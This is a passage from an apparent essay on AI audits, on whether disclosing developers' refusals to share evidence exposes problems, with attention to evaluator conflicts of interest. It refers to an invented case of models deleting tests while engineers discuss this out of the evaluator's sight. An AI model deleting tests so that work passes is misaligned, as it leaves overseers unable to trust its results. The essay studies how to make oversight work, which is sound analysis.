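Experiments suggest that people are less suspicious of silence than this, so a right to name every refusal may not be enough to make developers open their records. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants decide whether to reveal private information to others. In theory, everyone except those with the worst information should have revealed it, but participants revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Withholding could benefit them because many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Readers of AI audits rarely get such feedback, because the truth about a model may take years to emerge, if it emerges at all.

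#### Omissions that nobody knows about

In Grossman's example, the buyer can see the size of the box and knows that the seller has counted the apples. Readers of an AI audit often don't know how much evidence exists or whether the company has examined it. An evaluator can report that the company refused to provide the July logs only if the evaluator knows that the logs exist. In the invented case, if the engineers discussed the deletions in a channel the evaluator didn't know about, the evaluator could accurately list every refusal in the report, and readers would still have no hint of the problem.

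The company may also be silent because it does not know how often its models delete tests. If some developers have never measured this, customers can no longer infer a high rate from silence, and a developer with a bad result can pass for one that never measured. A developer that expects customers to punish bad results but excuse ignorance may therefore decide not to measure.

#### Refusals with innocent reasons

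A refusal is evidence of a problem only if companies with a problem refuse more often than companies without one. Suppose again that the chance of a serious problem is 20%, and that nine in ten companies with the problem refuse to share a certain kind of log. If only one in ten companies without the problem refuses, a refusal raises the chance of a problem to 69%. If eight in ten of them refuse, because the logs contain trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance only to 22%.

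A company with something to hide benefits when refusals are routine in its industry. OpenAI, for example, has a broad right to withhold material to protect intellectual property. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused, but readers will learn little from this unless they can judge whether intellectual property was the real reason.

Readers can also be too suspicious of these limits. Grossman assumes that disclosure costs the seller nothing, but an AI developer that opens its training records may lose a valuable method to a competitor. If the public took every refusal as an admission of fault, a developer with legitimate secrets might choose no audit over one that listed its refusals, since most audits are still voluntary.

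#### Readers who see only the headline

The argument also depends on readers noticing what is missing. HireVue's customers could read ORCAA's warning that the audit was not comprehensive, but a busy recruiter might see only "work as advertised" in the press release. That finding is short enough to repeat in conversation or advertising, while ORCAA took several paragraphs to explain the reasons for caution.

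Some readers, such as regulators and insurers, have the time and a reason to look further. They could record what each developer refused and compare refusals across developers, which would be much closer to the repeated feedback that made people more suspicious in the experiment. A customer who buys one coding tool is unlikely to do this. Disclosure is therefore a better remedy when an expert will use the report than when the developer will use it for publicity.

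#### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Disclosure also depends on how willing the evaluator is to embarrass the company. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models risk losing access to them. An evaluator facing that risk can mention every limit and still choose gentle words. "We did not review internal logs" and "The company refused to show us the logs that could have answered the question" may describe the same event, but only the second would alarm a reader. This pressure can affect even people who disclose a great deal, as the Hugging Face investigators showed when they admitted that they had future invitations in mind.

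One answer is for evaluators to disclose the pressure as well. Brundage and colleagues note that AEF-1, an early set of standards for evaluating advanced AI, requires evaluators to declare conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They recommend going further and barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they examine, since many experts in the field hold such shares. Both rules work best for financial conflicts. An unpaid evaluator that would have little to study without a developer's cooperation also has a conflict, but readers cannot easily tell how much it matters.

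The experience in Gujarat is a reason not to rely on such declarations. Everyone there knew that factories chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Knowing this kept the regulator from believing false reports but did not make the reports more accurate. The regulator considered them useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Reporting improved only when someone other than the factories chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work.
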